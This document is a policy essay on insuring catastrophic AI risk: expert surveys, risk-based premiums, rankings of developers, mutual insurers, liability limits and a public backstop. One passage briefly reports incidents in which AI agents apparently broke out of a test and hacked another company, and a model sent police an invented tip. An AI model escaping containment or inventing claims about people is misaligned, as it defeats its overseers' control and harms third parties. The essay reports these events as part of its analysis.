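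Suppose the survey asks whether a disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening each year. On average, respondents predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. "Yes" is then surprisingly common, so respondents who chose it earn a reward. Those who said no get nothing because their answer was less common than predicted.

This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately believes the chance is above 1% will expect more people to agree than the average respondent expects. They therefore expect "yes" to be surprisingly common and can earn the most by answering "yes." Someone who believes the opposite should answer "no" for the same reason.

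The method works only if respondents expect most of the others to be honest. It also rewards sincere answers whether or not they are correct, so experts who all make the same mistake would still be paid. Trout says that the available studies agree with the theory but that the method needs more testing.

Developers have a reason to understate the risk, because the answers determine their fees. Suppose the agency averages 100 answers and everyone believes the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster is 1%. The fee should be $100 million a year. If one developer answers zero, everyone's fee falls by $1 million. If five agree to answer zero, it falls by $5 million. A reward for honesty would have to be worth more than $1 million to a single developer to outweigh the saving from answering zero.

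Trout suggests either paying developers very large rewards for honesty or calculating each developer's fee without using its own answer. Under the second option, a developer could no longer lower its own fee by lying, but it could raise its competitors' fees by reporting a high risk. Trout expects this rivalry to stop developers from jointly understating the risk. The rivalry could also tempt them to overstate the risk, and the rewards for honesty would have to offset that temptation.

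Trout would also fine collusion heavily, reward people who report it, and make sure most respondents were independent experts. He would bar participants from surveying experts shortly before the official survey, because the method depends on people predicting answers from their own knowledge. These rules would be hard to enforce among a few companies whose staff know one another. Independent experts may also be scarce, since many of the people who understand frontier models best work or have worked for developers.

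A more basic problem is that the plan might not distinguish much between developers. In his sample question, Trout asks how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of compute. If the fee depended only on the answer, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for models trained with the same amount of compute. Trout saw the same flaw in the old federal fee for nuclear plants. His plan allows for individual fees, but they would reward safeguards only if the survey also covered each developer's safeguards.

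### Putting a cost on imagined catastrophes

A survey can estimate the probability of a disaster only if somebody has thought of it. In August 2026 Carpenter and colleagues proposed an AI version of the Treasury's yearly exercise on imagined terrorist attacks. The Treasury has run its exercise 11 times. Participation is compulsory for all but small insurers, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

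An AI scenario might describe a cyberattack or a biological weapon in enough detail for insurers to estimate the damage. Insurers already know how to value destroyed property and interrupted business, whatever the cause. With such a scenario, they could better estimate how much a catastrophe would cost, but not how likely it is or which developer is most likely to cause it.

Carpenter and colleagues had gone further in *Dark Speculation*, proposing that one team write scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters give each one a probability as well as a cost. The two groups would work independently, so that the people who invented a scenario would not also decide how plausible it was.

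An incomplete list of scenarios could still make the premium far too low. Suppose underwriters give one scenario a 1% yearly chance and a cost of $10 billion, and another a 0.1% chance and a cost of $200 billion. The expected cost is $100 million a year for the first and $200 million for the second. If the underwriters missed the rarer scenario, the premium would be a third of what it should be.

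Detailed scenarios could also help an insurer compare developers. If a scenario begins with criminals stealing a model, for example, developers with weak security are more exposed to it. The insurer would know which safeguards to inspect, even if it had little confidence in the overall probability.

### Experts disagree about the size of the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, held in late 2025 over three rounds in which they could see one another's reasoning. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments took no additional precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was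 21.5%, or about 4.7% a year.

Saeri and colleagues report that the experts behind those averages "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophic outcomes are, even after three survey rounds. Some of the experts volunteered, and volunteers may worry about AI more than other experts do.

Results from other surveys are very different, partly because the questions differ. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe, which range from 10% to 99.9%, though many gave no time frame.

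None of these surveys asked which developer was most dangerous. Disagreement about the total risk makes it hard to set any premium, flat or not. The table shows why for the four firms and a catastrophe that costs $10 billion. The experts agree that D accounts for 60% of the risk and A for 5%, so these shares are the same in every column, but they disagree about the total.

| Firm | Share of total risk | Premium if the total yearly chance is 0.2% | If it is 2% | If it is 20% |
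|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| B | 10% | $2 million | $20 million | $200 million |
| C | 25% | $5 million | $50 million | $500 million |
| D | 60% | $12 million | $120 million | $1.2 billion |
| Flat premium for each firm | | $5 million | $50 million | $500 million |

The flat premium also varies a hundredfold. Uncertainty about the total is a reason to doubt every number in the table, but only uncertainty about how the firms compare can justify charging A and D the same.

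### Can anyone rank the developers?

The best-known attempt to compare developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In July 2026 a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The other six scored between 0.33 (Mistral) and 1.32 (Meta).

These three companies also held the top three places in the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025). Below them, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh within about seven months.

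The grades would be a poor basis for premiums. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the panel agreed. It also admits that poor disclosure can be hard to tell from poor practice. In 2026, for the first time since the first edition, xAI did not return the institute's questionnaire, which may have lowered its grade even if its safety had not worsened.

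The index also covers matters such as privacy and watermarks, which have little to do with catastrophes. In the category on existential safety, the top three companies got a D or D+ and the other six all failed. The experts' grades in that category therefore separated the leaders from the rest but could not rank the other six.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the written safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. The index borrows its criteria for safety policies from SaferAI, the organization behind these scores, so they don't support the index independently. The scores also measure what companies promise in writing rather than what they do, so a company could raise its score by writing a better document.

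A developer with good safety practices can still pose a high risk, because more capable models can do more damage. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion catastrophe, and a careless developer with weaker models has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion one. The careful developer costs $20 million a year to insure and the careless one costs $10 million. An insurer that used safety grades alone would charge the careless developer more, even though it costs less to insure.

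An official insurer could do better than these outside raters if it had the right to inspect developers, as bank examiners inspect loans. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a similar plan for privately funded cover. Each developer would pay investors a base rate plus a surcharge based on an index of its audited safety practices, though nobody has built that index yet.

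### What weak evidence can justify

An insurer can use a rough ranking of risks when it lacks a precise one. If it has no ranking at all, a flat premium is actuarially fair given what the insurer knows. Suppose one of two developers has a 0.4% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion catastrophe and the other has a 1.2% chance, but the insurer has no idea which is which. Its best estimate for each is 0.8%, so both should pay $80 million a year.

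Now suppose an inspection makes the insurer 70% confident that the first developer is the riskier one. The first developer's expected cost is 70% of $120 million plus 30% of $40 million, or $96 million, and the other developer's is $64 million. Weak evidence therefore supports a gap in premiums, but of $32 million instead of the $80 million that certainty would justify.

The safer developer would still have a 30% chance of paying more. A government might reasonably decide that a $32 million difference is not worth the lawsuits, especially if developers could change the result by hiding problems from inspectors.

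The insurer could still reward developers for taking a precaution that it knows works. Suppose better protection against theft would cut either developer's risk by a tenth, saving the insurer $4 million a year at the safer developer and $12 million at the riskier one. The insurer could offer both a $4 million discount for adopting the protection, even if it didn't know which developer was safer.

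## Which AI developers would want premiums based on risk

No government appears to run an insurance program for catastrophic AI losses, although existing programs could pay for some, such as losses from a terrorist attack carried out with AI. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI companies should be liable for what they build (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He repeated the point on television a week later and said the labs "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*).

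Private cover is limited too. Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Some major insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies (Trout, 2026, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*).

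A US program would have few companies to bill. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names four that would have been audited twice a year under a House draft bill: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Meta is the most likely fifth.

### A lower bill and a costlier rival

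Suppose Firms A and D from the earlier example sell competing AI models, and A is confident that inspectors would rate it the safest. Each firm pays a flat premium of $50 million a year. Risk-based premiums would cut A's bill to $10 million and raise D's to $120 million. If D then raised its prices and 200,000 customers switched to A, A would gain another $20 million a year, assuming a yearly profit of $100 per customer.

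The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this kind of strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company that cuts its prices to drive out competitors loses money first and may never earn it back. Raising competitors' costs can be profitable immediately, even if they all stay in business. It can be profitable even when the company's own costs rise, as long as the price it can charge rises by more than its cost per unit does. A would therefore gain even if the new system raised A's own premium by $10 million, provided A still won those 200,000 customers.

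However, D might accept a lower profit instead of raising its prices, because a yearly premium is a fixed cost and doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer. A premium charged by usage would raise D's prices more directly. Otherwise the premium would help A mainly by leaving D with less to spend on its next model, and $70 million is very little to a company that spends billions on computing power. If the total risk were as high as in the most pessimistic column of the previous section's table, D would pay $700 million a year more than under a flat premium, which would be a noticeable expense.

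The rating might be worth more to A than the discount. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, cites Microsoft's 2023 promise to cover Copilot customers against copyright claims as an example of a credible signal of quality. Companies including OpenAI and Adobe made similar promises within months, so the promise soon stopped setting Microsoft apart. A low official premium would be harder to copy, because a competitor would have to earn the same rating.

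A might get risk-based premiums without winning a political fight. Suppose the insurer charges everyone $50 million but offers an accurate inspection to any firm that asks, and then charges that firm its expected cost. A and B ask at once, because each costs less than $50 million. C and D cost $85 million on average, so the insurer has to raise the standard price to that amount. C then asks for an inspection too, which leaves D paying its full $120 million. The same unraveling destroys a voluntary insurance pool, but if cover is compulsory, everyone stays insured.

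### Reasons to prefer one price

A developer cannot be sure how inspectors would rate it. If it would pay $10 million when rated safest and $120 million when rated riskiest, it should prefer a flat $50 million premium unless it is at least 64% confident of the good rating. Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders lack reliable ways to check leading developers' safety claims, so even a careful developer might get a bad rating. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that overconfidence is common in this young industry. Overconfident founders might choose to be rated and then get a bad rating.

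A single incident could also reverse the order. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide during a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Neither incident was a catastrophe, but an insurer that priced by near misses might have raised either company's premium. Over ten years, A could pay the highest premium for three years and still pay less in total than under the flat one, but a fourth year at the highest premium would eliminate the saving.

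A high premium would also damage a developer's reputation. With so few developers paying, the insurer could hardly keep each one's premium secret, and customers, investors and opponents in court could use a high one against the developer. To assess risk, inspectors would need to see unreleased models and security arrangements, and a leak could help competitors and thieves.

Finally, a developer may distrust whoever sets the rating. Bot Mutiny, citing Politico, reports that export controls shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models in the summer of 2026, after a rapid series of phone calls between officials and executives. President Trump publicly mocked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September. A company in that position could believe it is the safest developer and still not want the administration to set its premium.

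### What the companies supported and opposed

The developers have not had to take a position on federal AI premiums, but they have disagreed about several safety laws. California's SB 1047 would have required companies training the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024. Meta objected that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to download and modify. Anthropic asked for amendments, and after some were adopted, its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs." Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

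California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to let developers satisfy the state's rules by complying with federal or European ones, and Meta called the law a positive step after he signed it. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for New York's similar RAISE Act, while asking for a national standard.

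Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. A different Illinois bill that spring, SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for some catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. This protection would have resembled free insurance for developers, except that victims would have borne the losses. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

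The companies also disagreed about *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House to support it. Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 that July.

Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own political funds and planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules. These sums suggest that each side could afford to campaign over premiums,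 as one would expect from Olson's argument about small groups with large stakes.

This record seems to partly fit the idea that the developer most confident of its rating wants stricter rules. Anthropic has supported more of these laws than its competitors and scored highest in the AI Safety Index. Musk's support for SB 1047 fits less well, since his company xAI has scored near the bottom.

But all these laws sort companies by size or computing power. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Careful and careless developers above those thresholds have the same duties, much as safe and risky banks once paid the same rate for deposit insurance. A developer could therefore support such a law and still oppose a premium based on its own record. A request like Merck's in 1986, for a vaccine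 tax weighted by each product's side effects, would be stronger evidence that a developer wants premiums based on risk.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic's name does not appear in the draft (Rijo 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), but a company spokesperson confirmed that the bill represented its proposals (Ghaffary 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*).

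The draft bill covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and also has a revenue test of $500 million. Outside evaluators would assess developers' models every 180 days. The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to suspend a model, initially for 45 days, if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override state laws on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

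An evaluation every six months could give an insurer much of what it needs to set a risk-based premium. But developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves, without a license. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. A premium based on such audits would reward developers for choosing a lenient auditor.

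Hashim compares the draft unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026 that would require licensed auditors. But Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that licensing would not remove the conflict of interest, because developers would still typically choose and pay their auditors, as the sellers of mortgage bonds chose and paid credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. Weil would make developers buy liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims.

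Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the company had taken the damage thresholds from California law and that the draft left state liability law in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply at length and rejects most of it, arguing that the company chose to protect its business interests.

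The point about liability matters most for insurance, because a developer that remains liable has something to insure, while one with a legal shield has much less reason to care what a premium measures. The draft says little about whether Anthropic would accept premiums based on risk. It supports regular evaluation, but its high standard for suspending a model suggests that the company is wary of giving officials much power over individual developers.

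### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

Critics say leading developers favor safety rules because the rules keep out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." When AI companies later sought an exemption from antitrust law so they could slow development together, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor with different politics, argued in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the industry's proposed solutions all free it from ordinary law, including the laws against collusion.

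Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies, and that SB 53 does so. The exemption addresses the complaint about start-ups better than the complaint about companies that have just grown large. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion.

The fight over SB 1047 also fits the critics' theory poorly. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, even though they could have met its requirements more easily than almost any newcomer. Their opposition shows that large developers do not always see safety rules as an advantage, although Anthropic's motives may still have been self-interested.

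Risk-based premiums could also entrench the leading developers. Weil would have insurers charge more when a developer's risk is hard to judge, which would encourage developers to be open. But a newcomer whose models nobody had evaluated would also be charged more. If its models were less capable, it might still pay less overall than the leaders, because it could do less damage. Whether the premiums entrenched the leaders would therefore depend on who chose the risk measures, and each leader would push for the ones on which it did well.

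### A top score and a vote of no confidence

In November 2026, four months after Anthropic ranked first in the AI Safety Index, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called the company "not a safe AI company." The organizers criticized Anthropic for racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and for dropping in February its commitment to pause on its own if necessary. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark.

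Both judgments could be right. The index compares nine companies, and the safest of them could still be unsafe. The statement did not rank Anthropic against its competitors.

To set premiums, the insurer would have to turn such judgments into dollars. A competitor could cite the statement to challenge a discount for Anthropic, and Anthropic could cite the index if it were charged more than the others. Other companies would have similar disputes. An OpenAI employee who says he led the writing of its launch safety reports resigned in the fall of 2026 and called the company's culture "broken," while OpenAI said it continued to improve its safety measures.

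### Making developers pay for one another's disasters

Ratings might be more credible if the developers' own money depended on them. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the others should have to pay the rest, in proportion to how risky each one is.

Suppose D causes a $10 billion catastrophe and can pay only $4 billion. The other three owe $6 billion between them.

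| Firm | Equal shares | Shares based on risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2 billion | $0.75 billion |
| B | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| C | $2 billion | $3.75 billion |

The risk-based shares are much better for A than equal shares, but A would owe nothing under current law. D has a 1.2% chance each year of causing the catastrophe, so D alone would cost A an expected $9 million a year. So even the safest developer has a reason to oppose shared liability, at least until it expects Congress to impose some charge anyway.

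Friedman hopes that developers would watch one another and share safety tools to keep the bill down. To limit moral hazard, he would generally make the developer at fault use up its own money before the others pay. He recognizes that bankrupting a developer could be harmful if, for example, it was close to a major safety breakthrough. In that case, the others could pay earlier, as a loan to the developer.

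The formula Friedman suggests for measuring risk is less convincing. It would use computing power, the size of a developer's models, and revenue from AI products. He compares it to the FDIC's formula, but the FDIC also uses examiners' ratings. If developer A halved its risk by improving its security, none of Friedman's three measures would change, and A would owe the same share.

### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

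*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout, and Kvist, 2026) proposes that frontier developers set up a mutual insurer. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. The nuclear industry's mutual is the closest precedent. Developers know more about frontier models than almost any outside insurer, and as owners they would lose money if they undercharged a reckless member.

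Trout's 2025 paper concludes that such an insurer is unlikely to form by itself. He suggests that the government require developers to insure against catastrophic risks and forbid them to meet the requirement with a captive insurer that covers only its owner. Otherwise a developer could insure itself, and no competitor would have money at stake in its safety.

The voting rules would determine whether a mutual charged by risk. Suppose the four firms, with one vote each, decide whether to replace the flat $50 million premium with risk-based premiums. A and B gain, C pays the same and abstains, and D loses, so the change passes 2 to 1. One very risky member raises the average premium, so most of the others pay more than they cost to insure. But if votes were proportional to premiums, D would have 60% of the votes after the change, because it would pay $120 million of the $200 million total,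 and it could bring the flat premium back.

Members could also misuse their knowledge. A could exaggerate D's risk to raise its rival's costs, and inspectors from competing companies might learn trade secrets. Members who discuss prices and safety practices with each other could break antitrust law, so Friedman suggests an explicit exemption. Some senators sought a narrow exemption for AI companies in the 2026 defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but given the administration's "moat-digging" remark, a broad one would probably meet resistance.

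The mutual's proposers have a commercial interest in it. Kvist and Dattani founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout also works. AIUC develops standards, audits and risk models for insuring AI, which a mutual would need. It raised $15 million in its first funding round, according to Fortune (2025), while *AIUC $40m* (Neely 2026) gives a figure of $40 million. Trout says that AIUC did not fund the research for his 2025 paper. Kvist also used to work at Anthropic and has served on the board of the Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement against it. These ties are a reason to want the same argument from people who would not profit from a mutual, though they do not make the argument wrong.

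A mutual of a few companies could not pay for the largest catastrophes, so a government might still have to cover losses above its limit. The government could use the mutual's prices to divide the cost of that coverage among developers. If the mutual charged developer D twelve times as much as developer A, the government could do the same. But it should set the total itself, because if the federal premium were a multiple of the mutual's premium, every developer would save money by keeping the mutual's prices too low.

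## How much bargaining power AI developers would have over a public backstop

Congress could order AI developers to buy federal cover at any price it chose. But it would have to pass a law first, and its members would worry about harming companies that the economy and the military increasingly rely on. This gives developers bargaining power to get Congress to settle for less than it could legally demand.

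### Why Congress might settle for less

Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A business that has built its software on one company's model can't replace it quickly. The government is a customer too. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Because it has four suppliers, it can drop one, so its dependence gives developers much power only if they all resist the same demand. They could, because US antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together.

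Developers can also argue that any charge on them helps China, much as the US export credit agency cites foreign competition when it asks Congress for renewal. This argument is weak if the premium is modest. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). At that rate, the $120 million premium that Firm D owes in the four-firm example would be less than 0.4% of Anthropic's yearly revenue.

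Developers would have a stronger argument against conditions attached to the cover than against higher premiums. If a safety review delayed a new model by a month and cost Anthropic 5% of that month's revenue, the company would lose about $136 million. A developer might therefore accept a higher premium in return for fewer restrictions on releasing models.

AI companies also have power because of their weight in financial markets. Trout and colleagues report that the top AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT launched in 2022. They also warn that a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown. Officials who feared such a slowdown would find it hard to let a leading developer collapse.

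Finally, developers know more about their models than officials do, so they can dispute any official estimate of the risk. Government estimates can be badly wrong. By Trout's account, nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while the latest government report's estimate was once in 20,000. But the government can learn some things about AI that private insurers cannot, because it can run classified tests of whether a model helps people make weapons or attack computer networks. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government share summary scores from such tests with insurers.

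### How an expected rescue lowers the price

Telling developers to buy cover or bear their own losses is a weak threat if everyone expects the government to pay anyway. Suppose Firm D could pay for its $10 billion catastrophe without going bankrupt, and the government offers to cover the whole loss for a yearly premium. If D is certain that nobody would rescue it, the cover is worth $120 million a year, its full expected cost. If D sees an 80% chance of a free rescue, the cover is worth only a fifth as much, so D won't willingly pay more than $24 million.

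| Chance of a free rescue | Most that Firm A would pay | Most that Firm D would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 million | $120 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $60 million |
| 80% | $2 million | $24 million |
| 100% | nothing | nothing |

Doubts about liability lower these limits further. If D also saw only a 50% chance that a court would hold it responsible, it would pay at most $12 million. Even owners who expect no rescue will pay less for cover if a loss could bankrupt the company. The owners of a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so they have little reason to buy cover for the other $150 billion of a $200 billion loss.

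*Charity hazard* is the tendency to take less care because one expects the government to help. In his 2025 paper, Trout sets out two conditions for it to arise among AI developers. The first is that a catastrophe could be large enough to force an emergency response. He considers this condition met until researchers can rule out more of the dangers experts describe, such as AI agents disabling critical infrastructure. The second is that people see the industry as so important that the government would prop it up. Trout thinks this is becoming more likely because administrations of both parties increasingly treat AI as critical to national security and the economy.

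Trout counts bailouts of bankrupt companies as rescues, along with emergency services that contain the damage, public relief for victims, and cheap loans or generous contracts that help the industry recover. But his brief look at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggests that such help was quite limited there. The companies responsible relied on the government's emergency response, even if they ultimately repaid the cost.

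Trout adds that a disaster could provoke a crackdown instead, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. The more a developer expects a crackdown, the less it can count on a rescue. But a government could do both by paying the victims, keeping the models running and imposing strict new rules.

Trout and colleagues argue that the government cannot credibly disavow its implicit promise to rescue critical industries. That may be true for the industry and the victims, but the government might still credibly refuse to rescue shareholders. When a bank fails, the FDIC protects insured depositors and usually sells the bank's business to another bank, while shareholders are among the first to lose their money. If a law treated a failed AI developer the same way, its owners would have much more reason to pay for cover in advance. But the most capable buyers would be the developer's few competitors,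 and a sale to one of them would leave even fewer suppliers.

### What the government can offer

The most valuable thing the government could offer developers is a limit on liability. In 2024 Trout proposed making developers' liability for AI catastrophes strict, exclusive and limited, and requiring them to insure against it. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness. Exclusive liability would let them sue only the developer and not, for example, a business that used its model. In return, the developer would know the most it could owe.

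The government's offer is worth more to developers because they struggle to buy enough private insurance. Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reports that Anthropic told investors its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has given indemnities with no upper limit. That settlement was far smaller than the catastrophic losses a public backstop would cover.

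Some developers need a public backstop less than others. Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through captives, as Trout notes, and their other businesses could help pay for a large loss. OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer resources to cover one, so they would probably accept tougher terms.

The lack of private insurance could also weaken the government's position by uniting many businesses behind a demand for cheap public cover. *The coverage gap* reports that three insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, want regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business liability cover, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. If such exclusions spread, both AI developers and businesses that use AI would lose cover. In a similar situation, property owners and lenders joined insurers in supporting free terrorism reinsurance.

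Public contracts give the government limited power over AI developers. Even if the Defense Department spent the full $200 million on Anthropic's models in a single year, that would be about 0.6% of the company's annual revenue at its 2026 pace. Losing a contract could hurt a developer more by making other customers nervous than through the lost payments. The government has stronger tools, including the export controls that shut down two of Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026, but using them to force a company to accept a premium would invite a lawsuit.

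Congress would generally have more bargaining power before a catastrophe than during one. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, airlines received $5 billion in aid, access to up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, and a limit on their liability for the attacks. Congress had little time to argue about terms. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* argues for settling the terms of AI cover in advance, as the terrorism insurance program does for future attacks.

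Acting early does not guarantee the government a good deal, though. Congress set the terms of nuclear cover in 1957, when the industry was still small, but charged operators very little because it wanted them to build reactors.

### What proposals would ask in return

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of coverage. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the largest losses. To qualify, developers would have to meet criteria that change as the technology does. Those criteria would act as a crude price, because a developer could get coverage only by spending enough on safety.

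AI developers in Stetler's plan would pool smaller and more frequent losses than nuclear operators, who share the cost of a rare, very large accident. The pool could use data from these frequent losses to set risk-based premiums. But the developers would have less reason than nuclear operators to watch one another for catastrophic risks, since the government would bear more of those losses.

Stetler's precedents do not show what the federal layer should cost. Terrorism reinsurance is free until after an attack, nuclear operators owe equal charges after an accident, and the government subsidizes crop insurance premiums.

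Trout and colleagues (2026) would put a mutual insurer owned by the developers below the government's layer. In exchange for its backstop, the government could demand security measures, disclosure and contributions toward premiums. The contributions could pay for programs that address disruption from AI. Money spent that way would not be available for claims, so taxpayers would still bear the risk of a catastrophe. The mutual could supply the relative prices, but they leave a full treatment of the layers to future work.

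Allen (2026) wants insurance to speed up the use of AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes four recommendations, including a layered backstop introduced in stages and modeled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power.

A close copy of that Act would charge every developer the same amount after a catastrophe. The owners of the 95 reactors in the nuclear pool can together owe about $15.8 billion. To match that, five AI developers would each have to promise about $3.2 billion, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its 2026 pace. Google could probably pay this more easily than a younger company could. The government would therefore have to check that each developer could pay, or require collateral, before it relied on the pool.

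### The 2025 dispute over OpenAI's financing

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for the borrowing that pays for AI chips and data centers. She withdrew the remark within hours. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, responded that there would be "no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the United States had at least five major developers, so others would replace any that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

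Friar was talking about loan guarantees, not liability cover. A loan guarantee commits the government to repay lenders if a company cannot. If it cut the interest rate on $10 billion of borrowing from 8% to 6%, the company would save $200 million a year even if its models never harmed anyone. Liability cover pays people harmed by the models. A company with too few customers could need a loan guarantee but not liability cover, while a profitable company could need only liability cover.

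Altman had discussed the second kind of risk in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. He expected the government to end up as the insurer of last resort for AI, but he did not expect it to write policies as it does for nuclear power. He later explained that he meant disasters only a government could handle, such as a large cyberattack on infrastructure, not the rescue of a company. Even then, the government would bear some of the largest losses without collecting a premium, the problem Trout describes.

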